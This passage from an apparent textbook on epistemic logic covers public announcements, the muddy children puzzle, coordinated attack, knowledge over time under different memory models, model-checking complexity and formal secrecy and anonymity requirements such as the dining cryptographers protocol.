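Whatever follows from the values of the shared variables and the constraint is still common knowledge, because no link in a chain changes a variable that everyone sees. Other facts may be common knowledge too.

### Public announcements

Suppose that at 00 the operator says over a loudspeaker that the way is clear. The robot hears this, the operator knows that the robot hears it, and so on. A public announcement is a truthful statement that all the agents hear, and that they all know they all hear. To model the announcement of φ, we delete every state in which φ is false and keep the agents' relations between the remaining states.

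The operator's announcement deletes 11 and leaves 00 and 01. The way is clear in both, so this is now common knowledge. The operator still doesn't know whether the camera is giving a false alarm, since the operator can't distinguish 00 from 01. If the robot had instead announced "I know that the way is clear", only 00 would have remained.

In a description with variables, announcing φ adds φ to the constraint and does not change the sets O_a. If φ contains knowledge operators, we first replace it with the equivalent propositional formula, as in the earlier calculations. Constraints are always common knowledge, so announcing a basic fact makes it common knowledge.

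The language gets a new kind of formula, [φ]ψ, which means "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". If M|φ is the model M without the states where φ is false, then

M, s ⊨ [φ]ψ if and only if M, s ⊨ φ implies M|φ, s ⊨ ψ.

If φ is false at s, nobody can truthfully announce it there, and [φ]ψ counts as true.

*Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (Eckhardt and Pym, 2024) discusses a card game in which one announcement affects agents differently. Anne, Bob and Cath each hold one of the cards 0, 1 and 2 and see only their own. The actual deal is 012, meaning that Anne has 0, Bob has 1 and Cath has 2. Anne announces that she does not have card 1, which rules out 102 and 120. Cath had been unsure between 012 and 102, so she now knows the deal. Bob is still unsure between 012 and 210, because he holds card 1 and already knew that Anne did not have it. But he now knows that Cath knows the deal,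 since she would know it in either case.

Eckhardt and Pym also list axioms for announcements. The one for knowledge is

[φ]K_a ψ ↔ (φ → K_a [φ]ψ).

Agent a knows ψ after a true announcement of φ exactly when a knows beforehand that ψ will be true if someone announces φ. Similar axioms move announcements past the other connectives until they reach the basic facts, where [φ]p is equivalent to φ → p. For example, [p]K_a p becomes p → K_a (p → p), which is always true, so agent a knows p after any true announcement of p.

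### True statements that become false when announced

A true statement can become false when someone announces it. Basic facts stay true, because an announcement changes only what the agents know, but statements about that knowledge may not. Suppose that at 01 an engineer who can see both the corridor and the camera's output announces, "The way is clear, and the robot does not know it." After hearing this, the robot knows that the way is clear, so the engineer's statement is no longer true.

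This is ¬o ∧ ¬K_r ¬o, which is true only at 01. The announcement deletes the other two states, so the robot now knows that the way is clear, which makes the second half of the sentence false. The engineer did not lie, because the sentence described the situation before the announcement.

Logicians call sentences of the form p ∧ ¬K_a p Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Agent a can never know such a sentence, even when it is true. If a knew it, a would know p, but by the truth principle a would also not know p. Other agents can know it, and a group that includes a can have distributed knowledge of it. At 01, the robot and the operator have distributed knowledge that the way is clear but the robot does not know it. If they share their information, the sentence becomes false.

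### The muddy children

In the muddy children puzzle, an announcement is useful even though all the listeners already know it is true. Each child sees every forehead but their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are muddy, and they all answer at the same time. We assume that the children are truthful and reason perfectly, and that this is common knowledge.

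Suppose there are three children. Max and Nina are muddy and Otto is clean. We write this state as 110, listing the children in that order and using 1 for muddy and 0 for clean.

| Event | States left |
|---|---|
| before the father speaks | 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| father: "At least one of you is muddy" | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| first question: all three say no | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
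| second question: Max and Nina say yes, Otto says no | 110 |

Each child is unsure only about their own forehead, so each considers at most two states possible. At first, these are 110 and 010 for Max, 110 and 100 for Nina, and 110 and 111 for Otto.

The father's statement deletes 000. None of the three had considered that state possible, so they all answer "no" to the first question. If the state were 100, Max would have seen two clean faces and said "yes", so the three answers of "no" delete 100. They delete 010 and 001 for the same reason.

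Max had been unsure between 110 and 010, so he now knows that he is muddy, and Nina knows that she is too. Otto still considers 111 possible. He can rule it out when the other two say yes to the second question, because in 111 all three children would still have been unsure and said no. Otto then knows that he is clean.

In their first round of answers, the children in effect announce "none of us knows that they are muddy". Like a Moore sentence, this is true when they announce it and false immediately afterwards.

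Before the father spoke, everyone already knew that at least one child was muddy, because Max could see mud on Nina, Nina could see it on Max, and Otto could see it on both. But Max considered 010 possible, and in 010 Nina would have seen no mud and would have considered 000 possible. So Max did not know that Nina knew that at least one child was muddy. The father's statement is false in 000, which is two links from 110 by way of 010, so E of the statement was true before he spoke but E² was not.

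Without the father's announcement, 000 stays in the model, and every child is unsure about their own forehead in all eight states. Everyone answering "no" then eliminates no states, however often he asks. Halpern and Moses show that with k muddy children, E^(k−1) of the father's statement holds before he speaks but E^k does not, and that the muddy children need E^k to work out that they are muddy. The announcement makes E^n of the statement hold for every n at once. Telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped, since each child already knew the statement was true.

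The children do not have to learn infinitely many separate facts, although *Common knowledge revisited* notes that the definition of common knowledge seems to require this. Halpern and Moses describe it instead through an equation:

C φ ↔ E (φ ∧ C φ).

After the father speaks, the children are in a situation where everyone knows both that someone is muddy and that they are all in this situation. All the finite levels follow from that. (The equation has other solutions, such as a contradiction, and common knowledge is the weakest of them.)

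### The coordinated attack problem

The muddy children need only a finite level of knowledge, but some tasks require every level. In 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray described two generals camped on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

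General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives, but A does not know that it has arrived. B therefore has to acknowledge the message, then A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. As with Ann's e-mails to Bob about the dinner, each delivery adds only one level of knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues recommend that Ann and Bob use the phone instead, an option the generals do not have.

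A cleverer exchange of messages would not work either, as an argument by induction shows. If no message arrives, B knows nothing of a plan, so there is no joint attack. Suppose that k deliveries are never enough for a joint attack but that k + 1 are. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it were lost. Since the two always attack together, the intended receiver would then attack too. So k deliveries would be enough, which contradicts the assumption.

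Halpern and Moses give a second proof that explains the result in terms of common knowledge. It has two parts.

The first part shows that a joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Each general follows fixed rules that depend only on what that general has observed. So if A is attacking, A is also attacking in every situation that A cannot tell apart from the actual one. If the rules are correct, B is attacking in all of those situations too. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning so does B. Since every link from a situation with a joint attack leads to another such situation, every chain of links does too, so the attack is common knowledge.

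The second part shows that messages cannot create this common knowledge. If either general cannot tell two situations apart, a link joins them, so the generals have the same common knowledge in both. Take any situation in which some messages have arrived, and consider the last of them. Its sender has heard nothing since and cannot rule out that it was lost, so the generals would have the same common knowledge if it had been lost. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on back to the first. The generals therefore have the same common knowledge as they would if no message had arrived.

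The generals do not attack when no message arrives. Any rules that ensure neither general attacks alone therefore ensure that they never attack. This holds even on a night when every message gets through, because the proof requires only that the messenger could be captured. Some things can still become common knowledge without messages. For example, if both generals have accurate clocks, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

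### Uncertain delays

Guaranteeing delivery does not solve the problem if the generals are unsure how long it takes. In another example by Halpern and Moses, a message always arrives, either at once or after ε seconds, and it has no timestamp. The sender has to wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has it. The receiver cannot tell whether the message was sent just now or ε seconds ago, and so has to wait ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows it has arrived. The sender in turn has to allow for this wait. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, so the message never becomes common knowledge.

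The uncertain delivery time, rather than the delay itself, prevents common knowledge. If every message took exactly ε seconds to arrive, its sending would become common knowledge ε seconds later. The same would happen if the sender and receiver shared a clock and the sender wrote the sending time on the message.

All members of a group must gain common knowledge at the same instant, because as soon as it exists they all know that it does. Halpern and Moses prove that no new common knowledge can arise in a system with even slight uncertainty about timing, and argue that all practical systems have some. Strictly speaking, this applies to the father's announcement too, since the children may take in his words at slightly different moments. Modelling an announcement by deleting states is therefore an idealisation, which Halpern and Moses consider safe if the agents will never observe anything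 that contradicts it.

### What practical systems use instead

Most systems do not need their parts to act at exactly the same instant. Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of common knowledge for them by changing what "everyone knows" means in the equation above.

| Kind of common knowledge | When each agent has to know φ | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | at some moment within the same interval of ε seconds | actions within ε seconds of each other |
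| eventual common knowledge | at some time or other | actions that everyone takes sooner or later |
| timestamped common knowledge | when its own clock shows a given time T | actions at time T on each agent's own clock |

The sites of a distributed database, for example, usually record a transaction at slightly different times, so a designer has to make sure that nothing important depends on their records while they disagree. A broadcast that reaches every site within ε seconds of reaching the first gives the sites ε-common knowledge. If delivery is certain but has no time limit, messages can give them eventual common knowledge but not ε-common knowledge.

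Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, propose changing the definition of common knowledge. Their version links each agent's knowledge to an event that the agent observes. When A sends B a message, A knows its content, knows that B will know it on receiving the message, knows that B will then know that A knew it on sending the message, and so on. Sending and receiving can be hours apart. In one of their examples, two generals each need an hour to prepare for an attack at sundown. Around noon, one sends the other a message by an emissary who is certain to arrive within two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, so common knowledge in the usual sense does not arise before sundown. Under the new definition, the content of the message is common knowledge between the sender and the recipient, and both can prepare in time.

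Their definition agrees with the usual one when knowledge does not change over time, and it removes the difficulty about timing. Neither it nor eventual common knowledge helps Gray's generals, whose messages may never arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that over an unreliable channel, no rules that ever lead one general to attack can guarantee that the other will eventually attack too.

The remaining option is to accept a small risk. Varghese and Lynch showed in the 1990s how to limit this risk with randomness, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) analyse their method in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack*. The processes exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R, and an adversary decides which messages get lost. At the start, one process rolls a fair R-sided die and includes the result, k, in its messages. The adversary cannot see k.

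Each process keeps track of its "information level". Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that this level measures nested knowledge. A process at level 1 knows whether every process is ready to attack, a process at level 2 also knows that everyone knows this, and so on. At the end, a process attacks if it knows that all are ready and its level is at least k.

The levels of two processes never differ by more than one. If their levels are 3 and 4, both attack when k is 3 or less, and neither attacks when k is 5 or more. They disagree only when k is 4, which has probability 1/R, where R is the number of rounds. With 100 rounds, the risk of a lone attack is at most one in a hundred. If all processes are ready and every message arrives, they are certain to attack.

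Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also prove that no method can do better against such an adversary. Their proof uses a chain of situations that starts with no messages delivered and ends with all of them delivered. A process must attack with probability 0 at the start and 1 at the end. It must attack with the same probability in situations it cannot tell apart, and in any one situation, two processes' probabilities can differ by at most the permitted risk of disagreement. The probability therefore rises by at most that risk in each of R steps, so the risk must be at least 1/R. Varghese and Lynch had proved a slightly weaker bound of 1/(R + 1).

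## Knowledge over time, with and without memory

In the muddy children puzzle, Max uses his memory of the answers to the first question to work out that he is muddy. When we model the puzzle by deleting states, we assume this kind of memory, because a deleted state never comes back. Other agents forget, and some programs act only on their latest sensor reading. To compare agents that remember with agents that don't, we need formulas about what happens later and a definition of indistinguishability that takes memory into account.

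### Runs and temporal operators

A run r is one complete history of a system. It gives a state r(n) for every time n = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. A formula may be true at one time and false at the next, so we evaluate formulas at points, where the point (r, n) is the run r at time n. There are four temporal operators:

- X φ ("next φ") is true at (r, n) if φ is true at (r, n + 1).
- G φ ("always φ") is true at (r, n) if φ is true at (r, m) for every m ≥ n.
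- F φ ("eventually φ") is true at (r, n) if φ is true at (r, m) for some m ≥ n.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at (r, n) if ψ is true at (r, m) for some m ≥ n, and φ is true at every time from n up to but not including m.

The clause for knowledge is the same as before, except that it ranges over points, which may lie on other runs and at other times. The order of the operators matters. K_a F p means that a knows p will become true, perhaps without knowing when. F K_a p means that there will be a time when a knows that p is true.

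These operators describe a single run, and adding K to them gives the logic LTLK. A system can often continue in several ways from the same state. For such systems, Lomuscio and Penczek use a branching-time logic, CTLK, which puts A ("on every continuation") or E ("on some continuation") in front of each temporal operator. For example, EF K_a p means that agent a could come to know p. A third logic, CTL\*K, allows A and E anywhere and includes the other two.

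### Two reports from the camera

Suppose the robot has stopped in the corridor, and its camera reports twice on whether there is an obstacle ahead. The obstacle, if there is one, does not move. The camera never misses an obstacle and gives at most one false alarm. After the second report it switches off and its display stays blank. This leaves four runs, which we can name after their reports:

| Run | Obstacle | Time 1 | Time 2 | From time 3 |
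|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁₁ | yes | 1 | 1 | blank |
| r₁₀ | no | 1 | 0 | blank |
| r₀₁ | no | 0 | 1 | blank |
| r₀₀ | no | 0 | 0 | blank |

Let r₁₁ be the actual run. At time 2, a robot that remembers everything has seen 1 twice. This happens on no other run, so the robot knows that there is an obstacle. A memoryless robot sees only the second 1. It cannot rule out r₀₁, where the first report is 0 and the second is a false alarm, so it does not know that there is an obstacle.

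### Kinds of memory

In *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, Huang and van der Meyden distinguish four readings of knowledge over time, based on whether the agent remembers its past observations and whether it has a clock. Bounded memory gives a fifth reading. The definitions below use O_a, the set of variables that agent a can observe.

- **Memoryless:** a cannot tell (r, n) from (r′, m) if the states r(n) and r′(m) agree on O_a. The times n and m may differ.
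- **Memoryless with a clock:** the same, but n and m must also be equal.
- **Bounded memory:** a's current observation and the k observations before it are the same at both points.
- **Perfect recall with a clock:** n = m, and the states r(i) and r′(i) agree on O_a for every time i up to n.
- **Perfect recall without a clock:** a has made the same sequence of observations at both points, where an observation that stays the same for several steps counts only once.

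The last definition merges repetitions because an agent without a clock cannot notice a step that leaves its observation unchanged. The table applies all five definitions to the robot on run r₁₁, with k = 1 for bounded memory.

| What the robot has | Points it considers possible at time 2 | Knows of the obstacle at time 2 | Knows of it at time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| current display | (r₁₁, 1), (r₁₁, 2), (r₁₀, 1), (r₀₁, 2) | no | no |
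| current display and a clock | (r₁₁, 2), (r₀₁, 2) | no | no |
| current display and the one before | (r₁₁, 2) | yes | no |
| perfect recall without a clock | (r₁₁, 1), (r₁₁, 2), (r₁₀, 1) | no | yes |
| perfect recall and a clock | (r₁₁, 2) | yes | yes |

The robot with bounded memory knows about the obstacle at time 2 and then forgets. At time 3 it remembers only a 1 followed by a blank display, which also fits r₀₁.

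With perfect recall but no clock, the robot learns about the obstacle one step late. At time 2 it has seen only 1, and it cannot tell whether the second report has come in, because the display might still be showing the first report, which could be a false alarm. When the display goes blank, the robot knows that both reports have come in and that neither was 0.

An agent with a clock can learn from the fact that nothing has happened. Huang and van der Meyden (2011) point out in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* that many protocols rely on clocks for timeouts. If an acknowledgement always arrives within five seconds of a successful delivery, a sender with a clock knows after six seconds of silence that the delivery failed.

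Even a memoryless agent can know things about the past, because it knows how the system works. *A Lazy Approach to Temporal Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Gario and Tonetta) gives the example of a counter that goes from 0 to 10. An agent that sees 10 knows that the counter was at 5 earlier, whether or not it remembers seeing 5.

### A law for agents that remember

If an agent has perfect recall and a clock, the following law holds:

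K_a X φ → X K_a φ

In words, if a knows that φ will be true at the next step, then at the next step a will know φ. To see why, suppose that K_a X φ is true at (r, n), and take any point (r′, n + 1) that a cannot tell apart from (r, n + 1). Since a forgets nothing, it could not tell (r′, n) from (r, n) either. So X φ is true at (r′, n), which means φ is true at (r′, n + 1). This holds for every point that a considers possible at (r, n + 1), so a knows φ there.

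The memoryless robot violates the law on run r₀₁. At time 1 the display shows 0, so the robot knows the way is clear. It also knows the way will be clear at time 2, because obstacles do not appear. But at time 2 the display shows 1, and the robot can no longer rule out r₁₁. A clock would not help, since r₁₁ and r₀₁ both show 1 at time 2.

Without a clock, perfect recall is not enough for the law to hold. At time 1 on r₁₁, the robot considers (r₁₁, 1), (r₁₁, 2) and (r₁₀, 1) possible. The statement "if the display shows 1, there is an obstacle" is true one step after each of them, so the robot knows that it will be true next. But at time 2 the robot still considers (r₁₀, 1) possible. The display shows 1 there and the way is clear, so the robot does not know the statement at time 2.

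Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi show in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* that, for perfect recall with a clock, every valid formula can be proved from S5, the usual axioms for "next" and "until", and this law. If we assume nothing about memory, S5 and the temporal axioms are complete without any law connecting knowledge with time. Requiring a clock but not recall adds no law either, even though a clock can change what an agent knows in a particular system.

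For perfect recall without a clock, there is a weaker law:

K_a G φ → G K_a φ

If a knows that φ will always be true, then a will always know φ. An early draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* conjectured that adding this law to S5 and the temporal axioms gives a complete system, but van der Meyden showed in 1994 that it does not. Halpern and colleagues use a stronger axiom. Under this axiom, if a knows φ₁ now and at the next moment will know φ₂ but not φ₃, then a considers possible a future in which it keeps knowing φ₁ until it knows φ₂, and then keeps knowing φ₂ until φ₃ is false.

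### What stays known and what lapses

Perfect recall preserves knowledge of facts that the agent knows to be permanent, such as whether the obstacle in the example exists, but not of facts that can change. If the operator sees that a door is closed and then looks away, the operator no longer knows that it is closed, because someone may have opened it. The operator has forgotten nothing and still knows that the door *was* closed.

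An agent can also stop knowing that it is ignorant. At time 1 on r₁₁, the robot with perfect recall and a clock knows that it does not know whether there is an obstacle. At time 2 it does know whether there is one, so it can no longer know that it is ignorant. The law allows this because the robot never knew that its ignorance would last. In fact, it knew at time 1 that it would know at the next step whether there is an obstacle (K_r X Kw_r o).

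A memoryless agent can also lose knowledge of permanent facts, as on r₀₁. In Halpern and colleagues' account of the difference, once an agent with perfect recall rules out a run, it never considers that run possible again, whereas the memoryless robot rules out r₁₁ at time 1 and considers it possible again at time 2.

### Agents that do not learn

The converse of the law for perfect recall is

X K_a φ → K_a X φ.

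It means that if agent a will know φ at the next step, then a already knows that φ will be true at that step. The robot with perfect recall and a clock violates this at time 1 on r₁₁. It will know at time 2 that there is an obstacle, but at time 1 it does not know that there will be one, because it still considers r₁₀ possible.

The converse, X K_a φ → K_a X φ, holds for agents that have a clock and do not learn. An agent does not learn if it never rules out a run it now considers possible. A robot with a working clock but a disconnected camera is such an agent, since nothing it observes rules out a run. Halpern and colleagues show that adding the converse to S5 and the temporal axioms gives a complete system for these agents. If they also have perfect recall, both laws hold, so K_a X φ is equivalent to X K_a φ.

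Suppose that all agents have clocks, none of them learns, and every run starts in the same state. Each agent then considers every run possible at the start and never rules one out. At any time, all the agents therefore know the same things, namely whatever is true on every run at that time, so anything one agent knows is common knowledge.

### How hard it is to decide validity

Validity now means truth at every point of every system in a given class. In the 1980s, Halpern and Vardi classified 96 logics of knowledge and time by their language and their assumptions about memory, learning, clocks and initial states. They determined how hard it is to decide validity in each. Halpern and colleagues summarise the results for linear time, some of which build on work by Ladner and Reif. The table gives the results without and with perfect recall. These results are the same with or without a clock.

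| Language | No assumption about memory | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| one agent | polynomial space | doubly exponential time |
| several agents | polynomial space | nonelementary time |
| several agents and common knowledge | exponential time | undecidable |

"Nonelementary" means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Here the height grows with the formula's alternation depth, which counts how often nested knowledge operators switch from one agent to another. The formula K_a ¬K_a p has depth 1 and K_a ¬K_b K_a p has depth 3. With perfect recall and common knowledge, validity is undecidable and has no complete axiom system.

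Dima (2008) proved in *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* that no algorithm can decide whether a formula of the branching-time logic CTLK is satisfiable when agents have perfect recall and a clock, even if the formula contains no common knowledge operator.

### How hard it is to check one system

Engineers usually want to check one particular system, and this task, model checking, is often easier than deciding validity. With perfect recall, the histories an agent must remember grow without limit, but a model-checking algorithm can store only the agent's information set, which is the set of states the agent considers possible. At each step, the algorithm takes every state that could follow a state in the set and keeps those that match what the agent now observes. On r₁₁, for example, the robot considers two explanations possible after the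 first 1, an obstacle or a first false alarm. After the second 1, it considers only an obstacle possible.

A system with m states has 2ᵐ sets of states, so there are finitely many information sets. For formulas such as K_a K_b p, the algorithm also has to track what agent a considers possible about agent b's information set, which requires sets of sets of states. Each further switch between agents in the formula adds another exponential.

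Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2019), in *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, determined the exact complexity of model checking with perfect recall, a question that had been open for twenty years. For formulas of alternation depth at most k, the problem is complete for (k − 1)-fold exponential space in LTLK, CTLK and CTL\*K, with or without a clock. At depth 1 the bound is polynomial space, the same as for linear temporal logic without knowledge operators. The higher complexity therefore comes from formulas about agents' knowledge of other agents' knowledge, rather than those about only one agent's knowledge.

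The next table compares this theorem with earlier ones that Bozzelli and colleagues collect. All of them assume that the input lists the system's states one by one.

| Memory and language | LTLK | CTLK | CTL\*K |
|---|---|---|---|
| bounded memory, no clock | polynomial space | polynomial time | polynomial space |
| bounded memory and a clock | polynomial space | polynomial space | polynomial space |
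| perfect recall, depth k | (k − 1)-fold exponential space | the same | the same |
| perfect recall and common knowledge | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

In the first two rows, adding common knowledge does not change the result. Without a clock, Raimondi proved the result for CTLK, and Kong and Lomuscio proved the other two. With a clock, Engelhardt and colleagues proved the result for LTLK, and Huang and van der Meyden proved those for branching time. The undecidability in the last row goes back to van der Meyden and Shilov in 1999.

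A clock makes CTLK harder to check because the algorithm has to track the set of states the system could be in at a given time, and there may be exponentially many such sets. Huang and van der Meyden also found an easier fragment, in which formulas can express only that something holds on some continuation, either at the next step or eventually. A polynomial-time algorithm can check these formulas if it can use a solver for NP problems, such as propositional satisfiability.

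Restricting the formulas can also make model checking with perfect recall faster. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio show that, for formulas about knowledge and the past, checking time grows only polynomially with the size of the system for "positive" specifications and exponentially for "negative" ones, however deeply the knowledge operators are nested.

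Perfect recall can also be approximated by a fixed window of past observations. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu (2020), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall*, use a compact description of the system, for which model checking is PSPACE-complete even without memory. The problem stays in PSPACE with a window of fixed length, and takes at most exponential time if the length is part of the input. The number of states still grows quickly with the length of the window. An agent with 10 possible observations that remembers the current one and the previous five has up to 10⁶ local states.

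Belardinelli and colleagues prove that certain formulas, if true with a given window, are also true with every longer window and with perfect recall. This holds for formulas built without negation from basic facts, "and", "or", knowledge operators and temporal operators preceded by E. The converse fails for the robot with k = 1 at time 3. Statements about ignorance do not carry over, because a longer memory can end the ignorance.

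### When the set of observable variables changes

So far, each agent has observed the same variables throughout a run. In practice, these may change, for example when a user gets access to hidden data or a sensor fails. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) adds an operator for such changes. We can write Δ_a^O φ to mean that φ is true once agent a switches to observing the variables in O.

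Letting agents change which variables they observe makes little difference if they are memoryless. The algorithm only has to track each agent's current set of variables, and model checking remains PSPACE-complete. With perfect recall, the logic must record which set the agent used at each time. The agent cannot tell two histories apart if, at every time, they agree on the variables it observed then. When the agent switches sets, it gets information from both the old set and the new one at that moment.

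*Reasoning about Changes of Observational Power in Logics of Knowledge and Time* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2019) gives a security example with two levels of clearance. In simplified form, there are three possible runs, u, v and w, and a secret p is true only at the end of v. A user with level 1 cannot tell u from v, and a user with level 2 cannot tell v from w, so neither ever learns that p is true. But suppose the run is v and a user switches from level 1 to level 2 at the end. This user has already ruled out w and can now rule out u, so they know p. Two colleagues, one at each level, would have to pool their information to find this out.

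If L₁ and L₂ are the two sets of variables, the system satisfies both Δ^L₁ AG ¬K p and Δ^L₂ AG ¬K p, so each level is safe by itself. But it also satisfies Δ^L₁ EF Δ^L₂ K p, which describes the leak. The leak depends on memory, because a memoryless user would lose the level 1 view when switching to level 2 and still could not tell v from w.

Memory is also why a system can cope with losing a sensor. If the robot has perfect recall and its camera fails after reporting 1 twice, it still knows about the obstacle, but it would not if the camera had never worked. Barrière and colleagues use this to define a form of fault diagnosis that still works when a sensor fails.

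The new operator can express things that the old language cannot. To prove this, Barrière and colleagues change the security example so that level 2 no longer distinguishes the final states of u and v but still distinguishes the states before them. The change doesn't affect what a user who has had level 2 all along knows, because this user told the runs apart earlier and remembers. But a user who switches to level 2 at the end no longer learns the secret. Only a formula with the new operator can distinguish the changed system from the original.

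With one agent, their algorithm takes exponential time. With several, it takes k-fold exponential time for formulas with up to k nested knowledge operators. This matched the best general bound for CTL\*K when they published it. Later that year, Bozzelli and colleagues lowered the bound for fixed observations to (k − 1)-fold exponential space, so changing observations may require extra computation.

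With several agents, Barrière and colleagues assume that every switch is public. If Bob secretly gained access to a file, Ann might still believe that he did not know its contents, and S5 does not allow false beliefs. Their logic therefore cannot describe Ann's uncertainty about Bob's access to the medical file. Modelling that uncertainty still requires visibility atoms or an access variable that Ann does not see.

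## Writing requirements about what agents must and must not know

In the example with two levels of clearance, the requirement was that no user ever learns the secret. Temporal operators such as G and F cannot express this without K, because they describe one run at a time. To check that an alarm never sounds before a fault has occurred, an engineer can examine each run separately. But whether an observer has learned a secret also depends on other runs, because the secret is safe only if some run with the same observations has a different secret. Removing runs from a system can therefore break the requirement about the secret, though not the one about the alarm.

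The table gives formulas for five common requirements, each with a similar formula that is easy to write by mistake. Here i is an intruder or other observer, m is a monitor, and "Once f" means that f is true now or was true earlier in the run.

| Requirement | Formula | Plain reading | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| secrecy | G ¬Kw_i s | i never knows whether s is true | G ¬K_i s, which lets i learn that s is false |
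| anonymity | G ¬K_i p_b | i never knows that b did it | G ¬Kw_i p_b, which fails if i learns that nobody did it |
| diagnosis | G (f → F K_m Once f) | after any fault, m eventually knows that there has been one | G (f → F K_m f), which requires m to know of a fault while it is happening |
| knowledge before action | G (does_a α → K_a φ) | a does α only if it knows φ | G (K_a φ → does_a α), which lets a act without knowing φ |
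| knowledge about knowledge | G Kw_a Kw_b p | a always knows whether b has been informed about p | G Kw_a K_b p, which is true if a knows that p is false, even if a has no idea what b has heard |

Secrecy requirements call for "knows whether", while anonymity requirements call for "knows that". A patient who wants to keep a test result private does not want others to learn whether it is positive or negative. But an anonymous donor usually doesn't mind if people find out who did not make the donation.

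Some secrets have more than two possible values. Cimatti and colleagues give an example in which each voter chooses a whole number and a jury sees only the total. The jury must never know the first voter's number. To cover every possible vote with one formula, they add a variable, guess, which can start with any value and then never changes. The formula requires that the jury never know that the first vote equals guess.

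The requirement fails when everyone votes 0, because the total is then 0 and the jury knows every vote. Any voting procedure that publishes the total has this problem, so the engineer has to allow an exception for it. The formula also allows the jury to learn a lot of partial information, such as that nobody voted for a number above 3 when the total is 3.

### The dining cryptographers

*The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988) describes three cryptographers at a restaurant whose waiter tells them that someone has arranged to pay their bill anonymously. The payer is either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to find out whether the NSA is paying without exposing a colleague who wants to stay anonymous.

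Each pair among Ann, Bob and Cleo tosses a fair coin that only those two can see, so each person sees two of the three coins. Each then says aloud whether those two coins landed on the same side or on different sides. If one of the three is paying, that person says the opposite of what they see. One of them is paying if an odd number of people say "different", and the NSA is paying if the number is even.

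To analyse this by hand, we need nine variables:

- p_a, p_b and p_c say who is paying (all three are false if the NSA is);
- x is the coin that Ann and Bob see, y the one that Ann and Cleo see, and z the one that Bob and Cleo see, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails;
- d_a, d_b and d_c say who announces "different".

The constraint is that at most one of p_a, p_b and p_c is true, and that

d_a = p_a ⊕ x ⊕ y
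d_b = p_b ⊕ x ⊕ z
d_c = p_c ⊕ y ⊕ z

where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when an odd number of the values are 1. There are four possible payers and eight ways for the coins to land, so there are 32 admissible states. Each coin appears in two of the equations, so the coins cancel out when we combine all three:

d_a ⊕ d_b ⊕ d_c = p_a ⊕ p_b ⊕ p_c.

This is why counting the announcements of "different" reveals whether one of the three is paying.

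Ann sees her own two coins, knows whether she is paying, and hears every announcement, so O_a = {p_a, x, y, d_a, d_b, d_c}. She does not observe p_b, p_c or z. Suppose that Bob is paying and all three coins land heads. Two admissible states agree with everything Ann observes:

| State | Coin x | Coin y | Hidden coin z | Payer | Ann says | Bob says | Cleo says |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| actual | heads | heads | heads | Bob | same | different | same |
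| alternative | heads | heads | tails | Cleo | same | different | same |

In the actual state, Bob sees two heads and says the opposite. In the alternative, Bob truthfully reports a head and a tail, and Cleo, who also sees a head and a tail, says the opposite. Only Bob says "different" in both states, so Ann knows that Bob or Cleo is paying, but not which.

The same reasoning works however the coins land. In any state where Bob or Cleo is paying, reversing the values of z, p_b and p_c leaves both announcements the same, because the equations for d_b and d_c each contain two of the reversed values. Ann therefore cannot tell the new state from the old one, and the new state is admissible because exactly one of p_b and p_c is still true. If the NSA is paying, the same change would make both Bob and Cleo payers, which the constraint excludes. Ann then considers only one state possible and knows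 that no colleague is paying.

So after the announcements, the following formula is true in all 32 states:

¬p_a → (K_a (¬p_b ∧ ¬p_c) ∨ (K_a (p_b ∨ p_c) ∧ ¬K_a p_b ∧ ¬K_a p_c)).

If Ann is not paying, either she knows that neither colleague is, or she knows that one of them is but not which one. The position of K matters because the protocol is meant to achieve K_a (p_b ∨ p_c) and prevent K_a p_b ∨ K_a p_c.

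Rajaona and colleagues check a version of this formula without K_a (p_b ∨ p_c). By itself, that version would also be true of a dinner where nobody says anything. They make up for this with a second formula, which requires Ann to know that the combined result is 1 exactly when one of the diners is paying.

Their choice of observable variables is riskier. In their model, Ann observes only the combined result of the announcements and not who said what. Suppose the diners left out the coins and the payer simply said "I'm paying". Ann would hear whether it was Bob or Cleo, but the combined result would be 1 in either case, so in the model she would not know which of them was paying. The anonymity formula would therefore be true of a protocol with no anonymity. The hand analysis shows that Chaum's protocol satisfies the formula even when Ann observes the individual announcements, but a model that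 leaves them out could not have revealed a problem with them.

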